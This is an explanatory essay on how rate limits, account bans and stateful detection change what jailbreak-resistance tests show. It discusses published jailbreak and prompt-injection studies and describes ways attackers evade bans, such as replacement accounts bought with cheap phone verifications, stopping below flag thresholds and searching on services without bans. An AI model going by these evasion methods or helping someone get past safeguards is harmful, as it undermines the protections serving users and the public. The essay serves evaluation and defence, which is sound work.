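# Rate limits, account bans and stateful detection in tests of jailbreak resistance

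## What happens to repeated jailbreak attempts on a live service

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. AI companies and outside researchers test how well models and their safeguards resist jailbreaks, and most of these tests judge each request alone and let the tester try as often as they like. A company running a live service can instead cap the number of requests, compare each new request with earlier ones, and close the account of a user who keeps trying. A jailbreak that takes four hundred attempts to find in a test may therefore be out of reach for someone whose account is closed after ten, though that person may still be able to find it by spending an afternoon and opening a few new accounts.

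Besides the model's own training, the main obstacle to a jailbreak is usually a safety classifier, a separate AI system that detects dangerous requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. When a classifier or another safeguard classifies a request or answer as breaking the rules, the service records a flag.

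A query is flagged whenever the classifier labels it as forbidden, even if the label is wrong. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023), which concerns attacks on image filters, gives the example of a harmless puppy picture that a filter mistakes for forbidden content, which still counts as a flagged query. The opposite error matters more for jailbreaks. A request that gets past the classifier leaves no flag, so unless a later review catches the successful attempts, the flags on an attacker's account record only the failed ones.

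Tests usually measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals an attacker achieves within a stated number of attempts. The number of attempts can matter as much as the quality of the attack. If every attempt had a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker would succeed within five attempts about 23% of the time and within twenty attempts about 64% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's models, treats the number as a budget of *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

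### The path of one request

Chat services differ in which checks they run on a harmful request and in what order, but the first is typically a rate limit, which caps the number of requests or tokens (the fragments of words that models process) a user can send per minute or per day. A request over the limit gets an error regardless of its content.

The next step is an input check. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that runs a classifier on every incoming request, immediately rejects the harmful ones and logs the incident. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that Anthropic can also steer the model towards a safer answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's message. And when a biology classifier flags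 a request to its model Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to a model that knows less about biology. A tester has to watch for these cases, because the attempt has failed even though an answer comes back.

If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it. A refusal by the model does not necessarily produce a flag, and a classifier can flag a request that the model would have refused anyway. The number of failed attempts can therefore differ from the number of flagged attempts, and a rule that closes accounts after a set number of flags depends on the number flagged.

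The output check then examines the answer, usually together with the request. OpenAI does this in two tiers for Astra. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model examines those and blocks the high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activations while it writes. A suspicious pattern pauses the text until a second check clears or blocks it, but the user may already have received the opening lines. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes a stricter variant for users who may be breaking the rules, in which no text appears until the check has passed.

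All the steps so far can stop an answer, or at least the rest of it, before it reaches the user, but the remaining steps come too late for that. The service logs the flag, and an automated system or a person later reviews the account's activity. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, separates these steps in the same way. Its guardrails run while the service is generating the answer, and a separate abuse-monitoring system looks for recurring behaviour.

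In that second system, Microsoft first scores a customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether it looks intentional. Microsoft lists recurring jailbreak attempts as one sign of intent. An automated review then checks a sample of the suspicious material, and an employee may step in if the result is too uncertain. If the review confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and, except in severe or recurring cases, gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending or ending access.

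A ban is the most drastic action OpenAI can take. It may instead monitor an account more closely, restrict what the account can do in biology or cybersecurity, or move it to a stricter blocking configuration. Under the stricter configuration, the account's next request faces tougher checks, so a review that comes too late to stop one answer can still make the next one harder to get.

### Twenty attempts by one user

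A user might try twenty times to get the same harmful answer, rewording the request after each failure, and never succeed.

On the first service, every check is a stateless defence, meaning that its decision depends only on the current request or conversation. The classifier blocks the first attempt, the user tries something else, and the twentieth request is treated exactly as if it were the first. After twenty failed attempts, the log holds up to twenty flags that nobody has acted on, and the account is still open. The user can make attempt 21 as easily as attempt 1, and now knows twenty things that do not work.

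The second service closes an account at its fifth flag. If the classifier flags every attempt, the user can make only five of the twenty attempts on that account. If the model itself refuses every other attempt without triggering a classifier, the fifth flag comes at about the tenth attempt, so the same rule allows about twice as many. If the service counts flags only overnight, a user can make all twenty attempts in one evening before the ban takes effect.

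Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, set out the difference between the two kinds of decision formally. Dropping their subscript on the second classifier, a stateless decision is

$$C(x_t) \in \{0,1\}$$

and a stateful one is

$$C(x_t, S_{t-1}) \in \{0,1\}, \quad \text{then} \quad S_t = U(S_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the request at step $t$, and 1 means reject. $S$ is what the service has stored about earlier requests. It starts empty, and the rule $U$ updates it after each decision. In the five-flag ban, one of the simplest cases, $S$ is the number of flags on the account, $U$ adds one whenever the classifier flags a request, and $C$ rejects everything once $S$ has reached five.

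A ban of this kind is account-level enforcement, and the service only has to store a number to apply it. In stateful detection, the service stores earlier requests, or numerical summaries of them, and uses them to judge each new request. It can therefore reject a message that would look harmless alone because it closely resembles a dozen earlier ones that looked harmful. A classifier that reads a whole conversation still counts as stateless if the user can clear the history by starting a new conversation.

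A stateful check can run before the answer goes out, as an input classifier does, if the service can look up $S$ quickly enough. Account review also uses memory, but it happens after the answer has gone out. Review can be late without using memory, as when a reviewer reads last week's log one conversation at a time.

### Slowing attempts, removing feedback and ending access

Rate limits, stateful detection and bans affect the user in quite different ways in the example of the twenty attempts, though people tend to discuss them together as things that make jailbreaking harder.

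Suppose the service does no more than limit users to ten requests a day. The twenty attempts now take two days instead of an evening, but the user still gets all twenty. The delay therefore helps the defender only if something else happens in the meantime, such as the account review reaching this user. The developer may also fix weaknesses in that time. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so this user would face a somewhat different system on the second day.

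Removing the attacker's feedback is less obvious, and it depends on what the attacker can see. Outsiders normally have black-box access, meaning they can send requests and observe the replies but cannot inspect the model or its classifiers. Sabolić and colleagues assume a strict version, in which the attacker learns only whether the classifier flagged each request. This still tells the attacker whether the latest change helped, and many automated attacks need nothing else.

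Imagine, then, that after the fifth flag the service leaves the account open and simply blocks every request that resembles the earlier ones. The user can go on to attempt 20. Every reply is now a block, for rewordings that would have fooled the classifier as well as for those that would not, and a reply that never varies carries no information. The attempts still show up in a count of queries, though the last fifteen have taught the user nothing about how to get past the classifier. (They may well have taught the user that the service is comparing requests, which is worth something to an attacker who can start again elsewhere.)

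Ending access is the bluntest of these effects. With the 5% chance per attempt from earlier, a ban after five flagged attempts cuts the chance of success on one account from 64% over twenty attempts to 23%. The user can still make all twenty attempts by acquiring three more accounts. The money, time and exposure this takes is the replacement cost. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore argue that attackers should count flagged queries separately from the rest, since a flagged query may get the account banned, while an ordinary one costs almost nothing.

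How useful replacement accounts are depends on linkage, the service's ability to tell that requests from different accounts come from one actor. A service that can link accounts can carry old flags over to a new account and close it before it is useful, instead of letting it start with zero flags. Identity checks at sign-up make it harder for a banned person to register again. Linkage is harder when a business builds its own product on a provider's model, because the provider sees thousands of people as one customer. OpenAI lets such businesses attach a stable identifier to each end user, so that it can block one person without cutting off the whole business. It also tells them to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, since otherwise the block achieves little.

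All of this assumes a user who carries on regardless of the defence, which a competent attacker would not do. An adaptive attacker knows or infers that a defence exists and changes behaviour to suit it, for example by spreading requests over more accounts or avoiding requests that are likely to be flagged. OpenAI uses "adaptive" in a weaker sense, to describe simulated attackers in its multi-turn tests that adjust their strategy to the model's answers. An attacker can do that very well and still be banned after five flags, so a result against "adaptive" attackers is not evidence about bans unless the test included bans and the attackers could adapt to them.

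Keeping a record of flagged requests can also harm people who are doing nothing wrong. A false positive occurs when a service treats a legitimate request or user as malicious and blocks the request or penalises the user. Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers with a "safety margin", blocking some benign requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. With a stateless defence, each false positive loses the user only one answer. If the service counts flags, a security engineer who sends a thousand proper requests to a classifier that wrongly flags one in two hundred will collect five flags on average. On the second service above, that is enough to close the account if flags never expire. Stateful detection can also cause false positives because ordinary users often send similar requests too, so a service that blocks whatever resembles an attack can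 block them as well as the attacker.

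## What a per-request test leaves out

Most published figures on jailbreak resistance come from per-request evaluation, which judges each request alone. Two services that run the same model behind the same classifier get the same score on such a test, even if one closes an account after five flags and the other never closes any. The difference for a real attacker depends on how many attempts a successful jailbreak takes and how many of those attempts raise flags, neither of which a single-request success rate measures.

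### Success over k attempts

Suppose each attempt at a harmful goal works with probability $p$, regardless of how the earlier ones went. The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one works is

$$P(k) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Unless $p$ is exactly zero, $P(k)$ approaches 1 as $k$ grows. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts looks very safe one request at a time, but someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one. Halving $p$ doubles the average number of attempts needed, which is $1/p$, but this doesn't raise the attacker's costs if attempts are free.

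A tester doesn't need a separate experiment for each value of $k$. Given $M$ recorded attempts at a goal, of which $s$ succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them contains at least one success is exactly

$$1-\binom{M-s}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}.$$

If 4 of 200 attempts succeed, an attacker limited to ten attempts would succeed about 19% of the time. Without that limit, the first success would come at about attempt 40 on average. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which uses this calculation, warns that the attempts have to be different from one another. If a model always returns the same reply to the same prompt, a thousand attempts with that prompt count as only one. The paper recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts, where a result near 1 is good. The calculation also ignores the order of the attempts, so it doesn't suit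 an attacker who improves by learning from each failure.

### What happens over many attempts

The best-known demonstration is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which made up to 10,000 varied attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked once in plain words, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests. That rose to 41% within 100 varied attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% within 10,000 attempts, and a run with 100 attempts, which was enough to reach about 50%, cost $9.

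Those models are long out of date, but the way their success rates grew with more attempts is still instructive. If all 159 requests had been equally hard, 41% success within 100 attempts would imply a $p$ of about 0.5%, and nearly every request would have succeeded within 1,000. But more than a fifth had not succeeded after 10,000. Because some requests succeed almost at once and others take thousands of attempts, the average success rate rises much more slowly than the formula predicts.

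Hughes and colleagues described this slower growth with a power law, $-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b}$, where $N$ is the number of attempts and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data. They forecast the final success rates from only the first 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law, and argues that the apparent speed-up other researchers had reported at large $N$ may come from the limited size of the datasets. An evaluator can probably extrapolate a little past the attempts made, but I wouldn't trust the curve at a hundred times as many.

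The 41% figure supports only the conclusion that the model failed against anyone who could make 100 attempts per request, though people often infer more from it. The experiment did not measure how many people could do that on a service with bans.

Developers have since begun to publish success rates at several attempt counts, mostly for prompt injection. This attack hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email. In the table below, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Fable 5.1 from the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). The last column applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

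| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | 77.5% | over 99.9% |
| Fable 5.1, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

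In the coding test, nearly one attempt in ten succeeded, yet 9 of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts. A cybersecurity classifier had redirected 95% of these requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered them. The formula fits the bottom row only because successes were so rare there, five in 7,124 runs, that differences between scenarios hardly show. So a reader can't work out a persistent attacker's success rate from the one-attempt rate alone, and needs the developer to publish both.

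The coding test also shows that a safeguard's value can depend heavily on the number of attempts. Anthropic repeated the test with probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions. Against a stronger version of the automated attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts only fell from 38 to 36.

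These figures don't apply directly to account bans, because someone who plants instructions in an email needs no account on the service, and a ban would affect the person whose agent read the email. Anthropic calls the set-up a "deliberately permissive threat model", partly because repeated attempts increase the chance of detection.

In an internal jailbreak test described in the same system card, an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the protected model, learns when the safeguards block it, and can rewind to an earlier state to try something else. On a live service, rewinding would restore the conversation but leave the flag on the account. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 is about as robust as its predecessor in this test, but that result covers only the model and its classifiers and excludes any effect of bans.

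### A jailbreak that took 660,000 queries

Bans matter most when interpreting the attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, ran an automated search against the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block help with biological weapons and similar misuse. The search took about 660,000 queries and cost $330 against the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, and took about 800,000 queries and cost $210 against GPT-5's input classifier.

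Both searches found jailbreaks that also worked on questions not used in the search. The researchers scored the answers for specific technical details. Non-empty answers averaged 76% for GPT-5 and 26% for Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 68% with some further prompting. Both models scored zero without the attack.

Davies and colleagues used accounts that were exempt from bans. They write that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on standard accounts, and they list the large number of flags among the attack's limitations. A query in the Anthropic search cost about a twentieth of a cent, so the price of queries would be unlikely to deter an attacker, but the price of accounts might. If only one query in a hundred had raised a flag, the search would have produced 6,600 flags, enough to close 1,320 accounts if each were banned after five flags.

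The experiment shows that neither classifier could withstand a long automated search on its own. This is a serious finding, and both companies have since replicated the attack and started work on mitigations. The experiment does not show that anyone with $330 could do the same from an ordinary account. An ordinary account is subject to bans, the method took months to develop, and Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers. We also don't know whether bans would have stopped the search, because nobody tested it against them. Davies and colleagues expect that an effective defence will have to monitor batches of requests as well as single ones.

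### A chatbot that researchers left out

Bans can also distort the evidence by keeping a service out of a study. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, tried 85 known jailbreak prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, with 17,000 queries to each. The average success rate ranged from 21% on GPT-3.5 to 0.4% on Bard. They left out Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, because few jailbreak prompts existed in Chinese and because repeated failures on Ernie led to account suspension, which made a large experiment infeasible.

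Later in the same project, Deng and colleagues did test Ernie, but they used only 20 translated prompts and 20 questions because of rate limits and the risk of suspension. The success rate was 6.45%. If every attempt were equally likely to work, a user would need about 16 attempts on average, so whether suspensions protected Ernie would depend on whether they usually came sooner than that.

The main study compares four chatbots but leaves out Ernie, and this omission is systematic. The services that suspend accounts most readily are the hardest for outsiders to test in volume, so they are the most likely to be missing from large comparisons. Researchers who want to include them may need an exemption from bans, but they then measure the service without the defence that made it hard to test.

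### Search, manual tries and reuse

How much a ban hinders an attacker depends on how much they need to do on the target service. Some attackers have to run a long search there, some make a few manual tries, and others use a jailbreak that somebody found elsewhere.

Long searches are the most exposed to account-level defences. At a limit of ten requests a minute, 660,000 queries would take one account about 46 days. A long search also gives a system that compares requests many more to compare, and each flag moves the account closer to a ban.

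How much protection bans give depends on how reusable a successful jailbreak is. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful Best-of-N prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. Their method also runs a new search for each harmful request, so an attacker with many goals would risk a ban many times. The jailbreaks of Davies and colleagues carried over to new questions, so an attacker using them would have to complete the search only once.

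A few manual tries are much harder to stop with rate limits, account bans or stateful detection. Someone who rewords a request six times in an evening won't reach most rate limits and gives a detector few requests to compare. A ban at the fifth flag would prevent at most one of the six attempts.

Manual work can also go on for a long time without raising many flags. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. It reported 11 candidate breaks on individual tasks, but Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that ten consisted of requests its policy allows individually. A rule that counts flags would find few in such a case, though a detector that looks at the requests together might still find something.

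Account-level defences have the least to act on when a user copies an existing jailbreak. If it works the first time, the user has the answer before there is any flag, so the developer's main remedy is to fix the weakness itself. But copied jailbreaks often fail, especially on a different kind of target from the one they were written for. Deng and colleagues' main study used 85 existing prompts, many written for GPT models, which may partly explain why they worked much better on GPT-3.5 than on Bard.

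An attacker can also combine these approaches by searching on a system that doesn't ban anyone, then using the result on one that does. Partial knowledge of what works also shortens the search. When Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with another known technique, the attempts needed to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. Bans that make the longer search impractical might only inconvenience an attacker who needs 274.

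Anthropic's scale for the severity of jailbreaks partly accounts for this with a criterion called "discoverability", which is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. Discoverability can change suddenly, because a jailbreak that took 660,000 queries to find takes one query to use after somebody publishes it.

### Should testers have unlimited attempts?

The main reason to give testers unlimited attempts is that a limit can only lower an attack's success rate. If an attack fails without any limit, it will also fail on a service that bans people, however well the bans work. The tester then doesn't have to guess how many accounts an attacker can get, or rely on an enforcement policy that the company may keep secret and can change at any time. Exempting testers from limits and bans also helps uncover weaknesses. If the companies had banned Davies and colleagues on the first day, they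 might have learned about the flaw in their classifiers from a malicious attacker instead.

This bound on the worst case holds only for the attack that the tester ran. Davies and colleagues also tried a version of Best-of-N on a simpler classifier they had built. It made little progress, while their own method succeeded within about 30,000 queries. A tester who had only Best-of-N could have run it for a very long time and wrongly concluded that the classifier was secure.

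The main objection to testing with unlimited attempts is that it understates what an attack would cost. The $330 covers queries but not accounts, which were free for these researchers but would not be for most attackers. It looks very cheap next to an earlier public challenge, in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its classifiers and participants found just one in about 3,700 hours of work. A developer who ranked threats by the cost of queries would put the automated search far ahead of a patient person who raises three flags, but on a service that enforces bans, the person could easily be the greater threat. The developer might then spend months hardening a classifier against a search that account enforcement would have stopped in an hour.

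Allowing many attempts can also make different systems look the same. Against the stronger coding attacker in Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 and a version of Sonnet 5 that answered without a separate reasoning step both failed in all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. But 87% of individual attempts succeeded against Fable 5, compared with only 40% against Sonnet 5. That difference would matter to an attacker limited to one or two attempts, but it would not appear in a table that reported only scenario results.

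On balance, the exemption from bans seems worth keeping, provided that testers record every flag and publish the success rate at each number of attempts instead of only a final figure. They can then continue past the point where an ordinary account would have been banned and mark that point in the results. This gives readers both the worst case for that attack and an estimate for an ordinary account. However, the estimate assumes that the attacker ignores the threat of a ban, and one who adapts to avoid it might get further on the same account.

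## Recording a service's limits, bans and replacement costs

To mark the point in a test at which a service would have closed an ordinary account, an evaluator needs to know the service's rules. Companies publish these in pieces, across rate-limit tables, help pages, developer guides and system cards, and they keep some of them secret. The evaluator should collect what there is before the first attempt, on a form like this one:

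| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Caps | Requests, tokens and spending allowed per minute, day and month |
| Trigger | Which safeguards raise a flag, and whether a refusal by the model counts |
| Threshold | Flags before the service acts, and the period over which it counts them |
| Delay | Time between crossing the threshold and losing access |
| Action | Warning, stricter checks, suspension or ban |
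| Unit | End user, account, project, organisation, payment method or person |
| Identity check | When the service asks for proof of identity, and what it accepts |
| Appeal | Whether a banned user can get a review, and how |

Each entry needs a date because both the rules and the pages that describe them change often. In June 2026, OpenAI said on a help page that a high volume of risky requests could trigger extra checks on every later request from the same account. The July version left this out, and an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI changed the rule or only the wording.

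### Caps on requests and spending

Anthropic publishes the most detailed caps of the three big American developers. According to its *Rate limits*, an organisation on the Start tier, the lowest standard tier, is capped at 1,000 to 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model, and $500 of spending a month. On the Scale tier the caps are 10,000 to 13,000 requests a minute and $200,000 a month. New customers may begin on an Evaluation tier with lower caps. Anthropic doesn't list these caps, which rise as the customer builds up a history.

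OpenAI and Google limit requests per day as well as per minute, but they show customers their exact limits only in their own accounts, so an evaluator has to get them from the account that will run the test. OpenAI also returns the current limit and the remaining allowance with its API responses, so a test script can log both. Failed requests still count towards OpenAI's per-minute limit.

The 660,000-query search that Davies and colleagues ran against Anthropic's classifiers shows how much these caps would slow an attacker with one account.

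| Cap | Time for 660,000 queries |
|---|---|
| 4,000 a minute (Anthropic's Start tier, newest models) | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| 1,000 a minute (Start tier, older models) | 11 hours |
| 50 a minute (an earlier entry-level cap at Anthropic) | about 9 days |
| 100 a day (hypothetical) | about 18 years |

The 50-a-minute figure comes from SitePoint, a website for developers, which described how quickly users of Anthropic's coding tool could reach that limit. Anthropic has since raised the cap at least twentyfold. Companies set these caps largely to share out computing capacity, so they tend to rise as capacity grows. A search that would have taken nine days now takes eleven hours, even if the classifiers are as good as before. Any safety argument that relies on a per-minute cap needs rechecking whenever the cap changes.

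A daily cap is much more restrictive than a per-minute cap with a similar number. A limit of 50 requests a minute allows 72,000 a day, 720 times the hypothetical cap of 100 a day in the last row. But few businesses could build a product on 100 requests a day, so a cap that low is realistic only for consumer apps or for a few dangerous capabilities.

Token caps can take effect before request caps do. On the Start tier, Fable 5.2 accepts 4,000 requests a minute but only 500,000 input tokens, not counting cached text. Requests averaging 2,000 uncached tokens would reach the token cap at 250 a minute. At that rate, 660,000 requests would take about 44 hours, compared with less than three hours under the request cap alone.

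Spending caps would hardly have affected this search. It cost $330, which fits within one month's allowance on the Start tier. Google limits customers on its first paid tier to $10 in any ten minutes, so the search would take at least five and a half hours there.

All these times assume that the attacker can send many requests at once. If the attacker had to wait five seconds for each answer before sending the next request, 660,000 requests would take 38 days under any of the per-minute caps above. The evaluator should record how many requests the attack ran in parallel, because a time calculated from the cap alone could be far too short.

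### Flags, warnings and the delay before a ban

A failed jailbreak can count against a user even if the model never gives a harmful answer. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass its safety filters among the reasons for an account warning, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* treats attempts to circumvent safety protections as a sign of misuse. Neither company specifies whether a plain refusal adds to an account's record. The example of the twenty attempts showed that this detail alone can double the number of attempts a user gets.

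The number of flags that leads a company to act is the most important entry on the form, and none of the three companies gives it. OpenAI acts when an organisation hits its risk thresholds "repeatedly", Anthropic bans for "repeated violations", and Google may send a project for manual review if it "consistently" shows suspicious activity. The companies have good reason to be vague, because an attacker who knew that the fifth flag closed the account could stop at four. OpenAI adds that its thresholds differ between products and will keep changing. It also keeps a fuller report on its safeguards internal, partly because some details could help attackers. An outside evaluator will usually have to write "unknown" for this entry and calculate results for several possible values.

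More is public about the delay before a cutoff. According to its developer guide on safety checks, OpenAI first returns an error message and emails the organisation a warning. If the risky requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5. At 50 requests a minute, someone could send 504,000 requests in those seven days, about three-quarters of the long search. That is close to the worst case, since OpenAI can act against an individual user sooner and some of the requests would presumably return errors.

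Seven days means something else in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for customers using its specialised cybersecurity models. Crossing a threshold can lead to a seven-day loss of access while OpenAI reviews the activity. An evaluator who confused the two meanings would record a week of further attempts for an attacker who had no access during that week.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a different process for threats of violence, in which automated systems flag an account and trained staff then read the conversation in context. If the staff decide that the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. The delay that matters to an attacker is therefore the wait for a reviewer, and OpenAI doesn't publish how long that is.

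Google's *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini API list the steps Google takes against violations but give no times for them. Google first emails the customer, then imposes temporary limits, then temporary suspension and, for serious violations, permanent closure. It keeps prompts and answers for 55 days to look for abuse. After that, an old attempt can presumably count against a project only through flags or notes Google has kept.

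OpenAI can also change how the model behaves for a suspicious account. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts judged to be higher risk get a setting in which the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests and the monitoring systems take in more context. A test that opens a fresh account for every attempt would miss this setting, though a real user on their thirtieth attempt might encounter it.

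Bans are also part of OpenAI's safety case for Astra. Its threat model for biological weapons assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. OpenAI is therefore less worried about a single answer that slips past one safeguard, and relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to slow people down. The system card reports test results for refusals and blocks, but its section on account enforcement doesn't report how many attempts an account makes, or how much time passes, before it is banned. Those two figures would be among the most useful additions to the card if attackers do need repeated help.

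### Whom the ban covers

OpenAI can ban an organisation or, in some cases, a person. It can also use the safety identifiers described earlier to block a single end user of another company's product. According to the guide on safety checks, OpenAI cannot currently undo a block on an identifier. However, the identifiers are optional, and the business creates them, typically by scrambling an email address or internal user number. A blocked user who signs up again with a new email address may therefore get a new identifier.

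When OpenAI bans someone for a violent threat, it may also close the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. To do this, it has to link accounts to the same person. OpenAI doesn't explain how it does so, because that would help people avoid detection.

Google applies its rate limits to each project, but it can restrict a user's whole Google account for repeated violations in its consumer products, and a permanent closure under the Gemini API rules can include other Google services. The risk of losing years of email and photographs would deter many people who wouldn't mind losing access to a chatbot, but not someone who had just opened the account to break the rules.

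The three companies' rules on these pages don't cover banning payment methods, although Anthropic has used shared payment methods as evidence that accounts were linked. An evaluator who can talk to a company's staff should ask whether it bans payment methods, because a bank card is harder to replace than an email address.

### Apps, APIs, cloud services and downloads

The same model often has different limits depending on how the user reaches it. A result from one route may not apply to another, so each route needs its own form.

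Consumer chat apps usually cap users' messages, and reaching a cap can change the model as well as slow the user down. OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5, launched in 2025, that a smaller version would handle the remaining queries once a user had reached the limit. A tester who didn't notice the switch would count attempts on two models as attempts on one. A flag in one app may also affect the user in another. The help page from June 2026 warned that activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could lead to extra checks in ChatGPT on the same account.

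Developers use direct API access to send requests from code, and it allows far more attempts per hour than a chat window. Most of the published caps and warning periods apply to this route. It is usually the most important one to record because a long automated search is practical there.

Cloud companies also sell access to models, and they differ in how they split tasks such as billing, rate limiting and abuse monitoring with the model's developer. Amazon handles the billing for its Claude Platform on AWS, but Anthropic manages the rate limits, according to AWS's *Rate limits*. Microsoft runs its own abuse monitoring for the OpenAI models it sells. Google's cloud documentation describes lighter monitoring than the Gemini API has. Automated classifiers look for abuse, and Google may log a customer's prompts if they find something that needs investigating. A reviewer may therefore have little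 history to compare with the suspicious request. The evaluator should also ask whether a customer banned on one route can still use the same model through another.

Once someone has downloaded a model to their own computer, the developer can't count attempts, record flags or withdraw access, and only the speed of the hardware limits attempts. A company that hosts a downloadable model can impose its own limits, but users can run the model elsewhere. For downloadable models, the success rate with unlimited attempts is the right figure to use, and the form should show "none" in nearly every row.

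### Anthropic's ban counts

Developers ban accounts in large numbers. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. It later reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 (August 2025 update), 1.45 million for the second half (January 2026 update) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July 2026 update). The last figure is nearly eight times the previous one and averages about 63,000 bans a day.

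These totals are very weak evidence about jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason, and people lose accounts for many other things, such as being under 18 or signing up from an unsupported country. The first two reports mentioned only violations of the usage policy as grounds for bans, while the two from 2026 also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Some of the increase could therefore come from enforcing different rules or counting more kinds of ban. Growth in the number of users, more fraud and better detection could also each explain part of it.

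The counts also leave out how long each account lasted before Anthropic banned it. An account closed after three requests counts the same as one closed after 50,000. That difference matters more to an evaluator than the total.

The figures also don't show how many people came back after a ban. Anthropic counts accounts, so one person who loses ten accounts adds ten to the total. Strict enforcement would produce a high count, but so would replacement accounts cheap enough that banned users kept opening new ones. Readers could tell these apart only if Anthropic published an estimate of how many banned accounts belonged to people it had banned before.

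The totals do establish that bans are a routine part of how the service works. (Anthropic also publishes the number of appeals and overturned bans, which matter more for the harm to legitimate users.)

### What a replacement account costs

The best price data come from research on fake accounts in general. Many online platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and sellers offer numbers that receive these codes for other people. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

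Prices vary widely between countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. When they tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%, so the advertised price can be well below the real cost of a working account.

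In the earlier example of a five-flag ban, the long search would have used up 1,320 accounts. Phone verification for that many accounts would cost about $343 at the average American price, which is roughly as much as the queries, and about $6,500 at the average Japanese price.

These figures cover only part of the replacement cost. The announcement lists prices for social media, shopping and messaging platforms but none for AI services, which may be better or worse at rejecting fake sign-ups. An API account usually also needs a payment method, and the service may ask for identification.

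Replacing an account also takes time, especially for an attacker who needs to send many requests. A new organisation at Anthropic may start on the lower Evaluation tier. Google moves customers to its second paid tier only after they have paid $100 and three days have passed since their first payment. The third tier requires $1,000 and 30 days. Someone who loses a third-tier account therefore needs at least 30 days to regain the same limits by the normal route.

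The remaining replacement cost is the risk of exposure, which is hard to quantify. Each new account gives the service another chance to notice a shared address, payment method or pattern of activity, and a user it identifies may face legal consequences as well as another ban.

### What the fraudulent-account networks show

The best evidence that determined organisations can pay these costs comes from a different kind of misuse, unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in violation of Anthropic's terms and regional restrictions.

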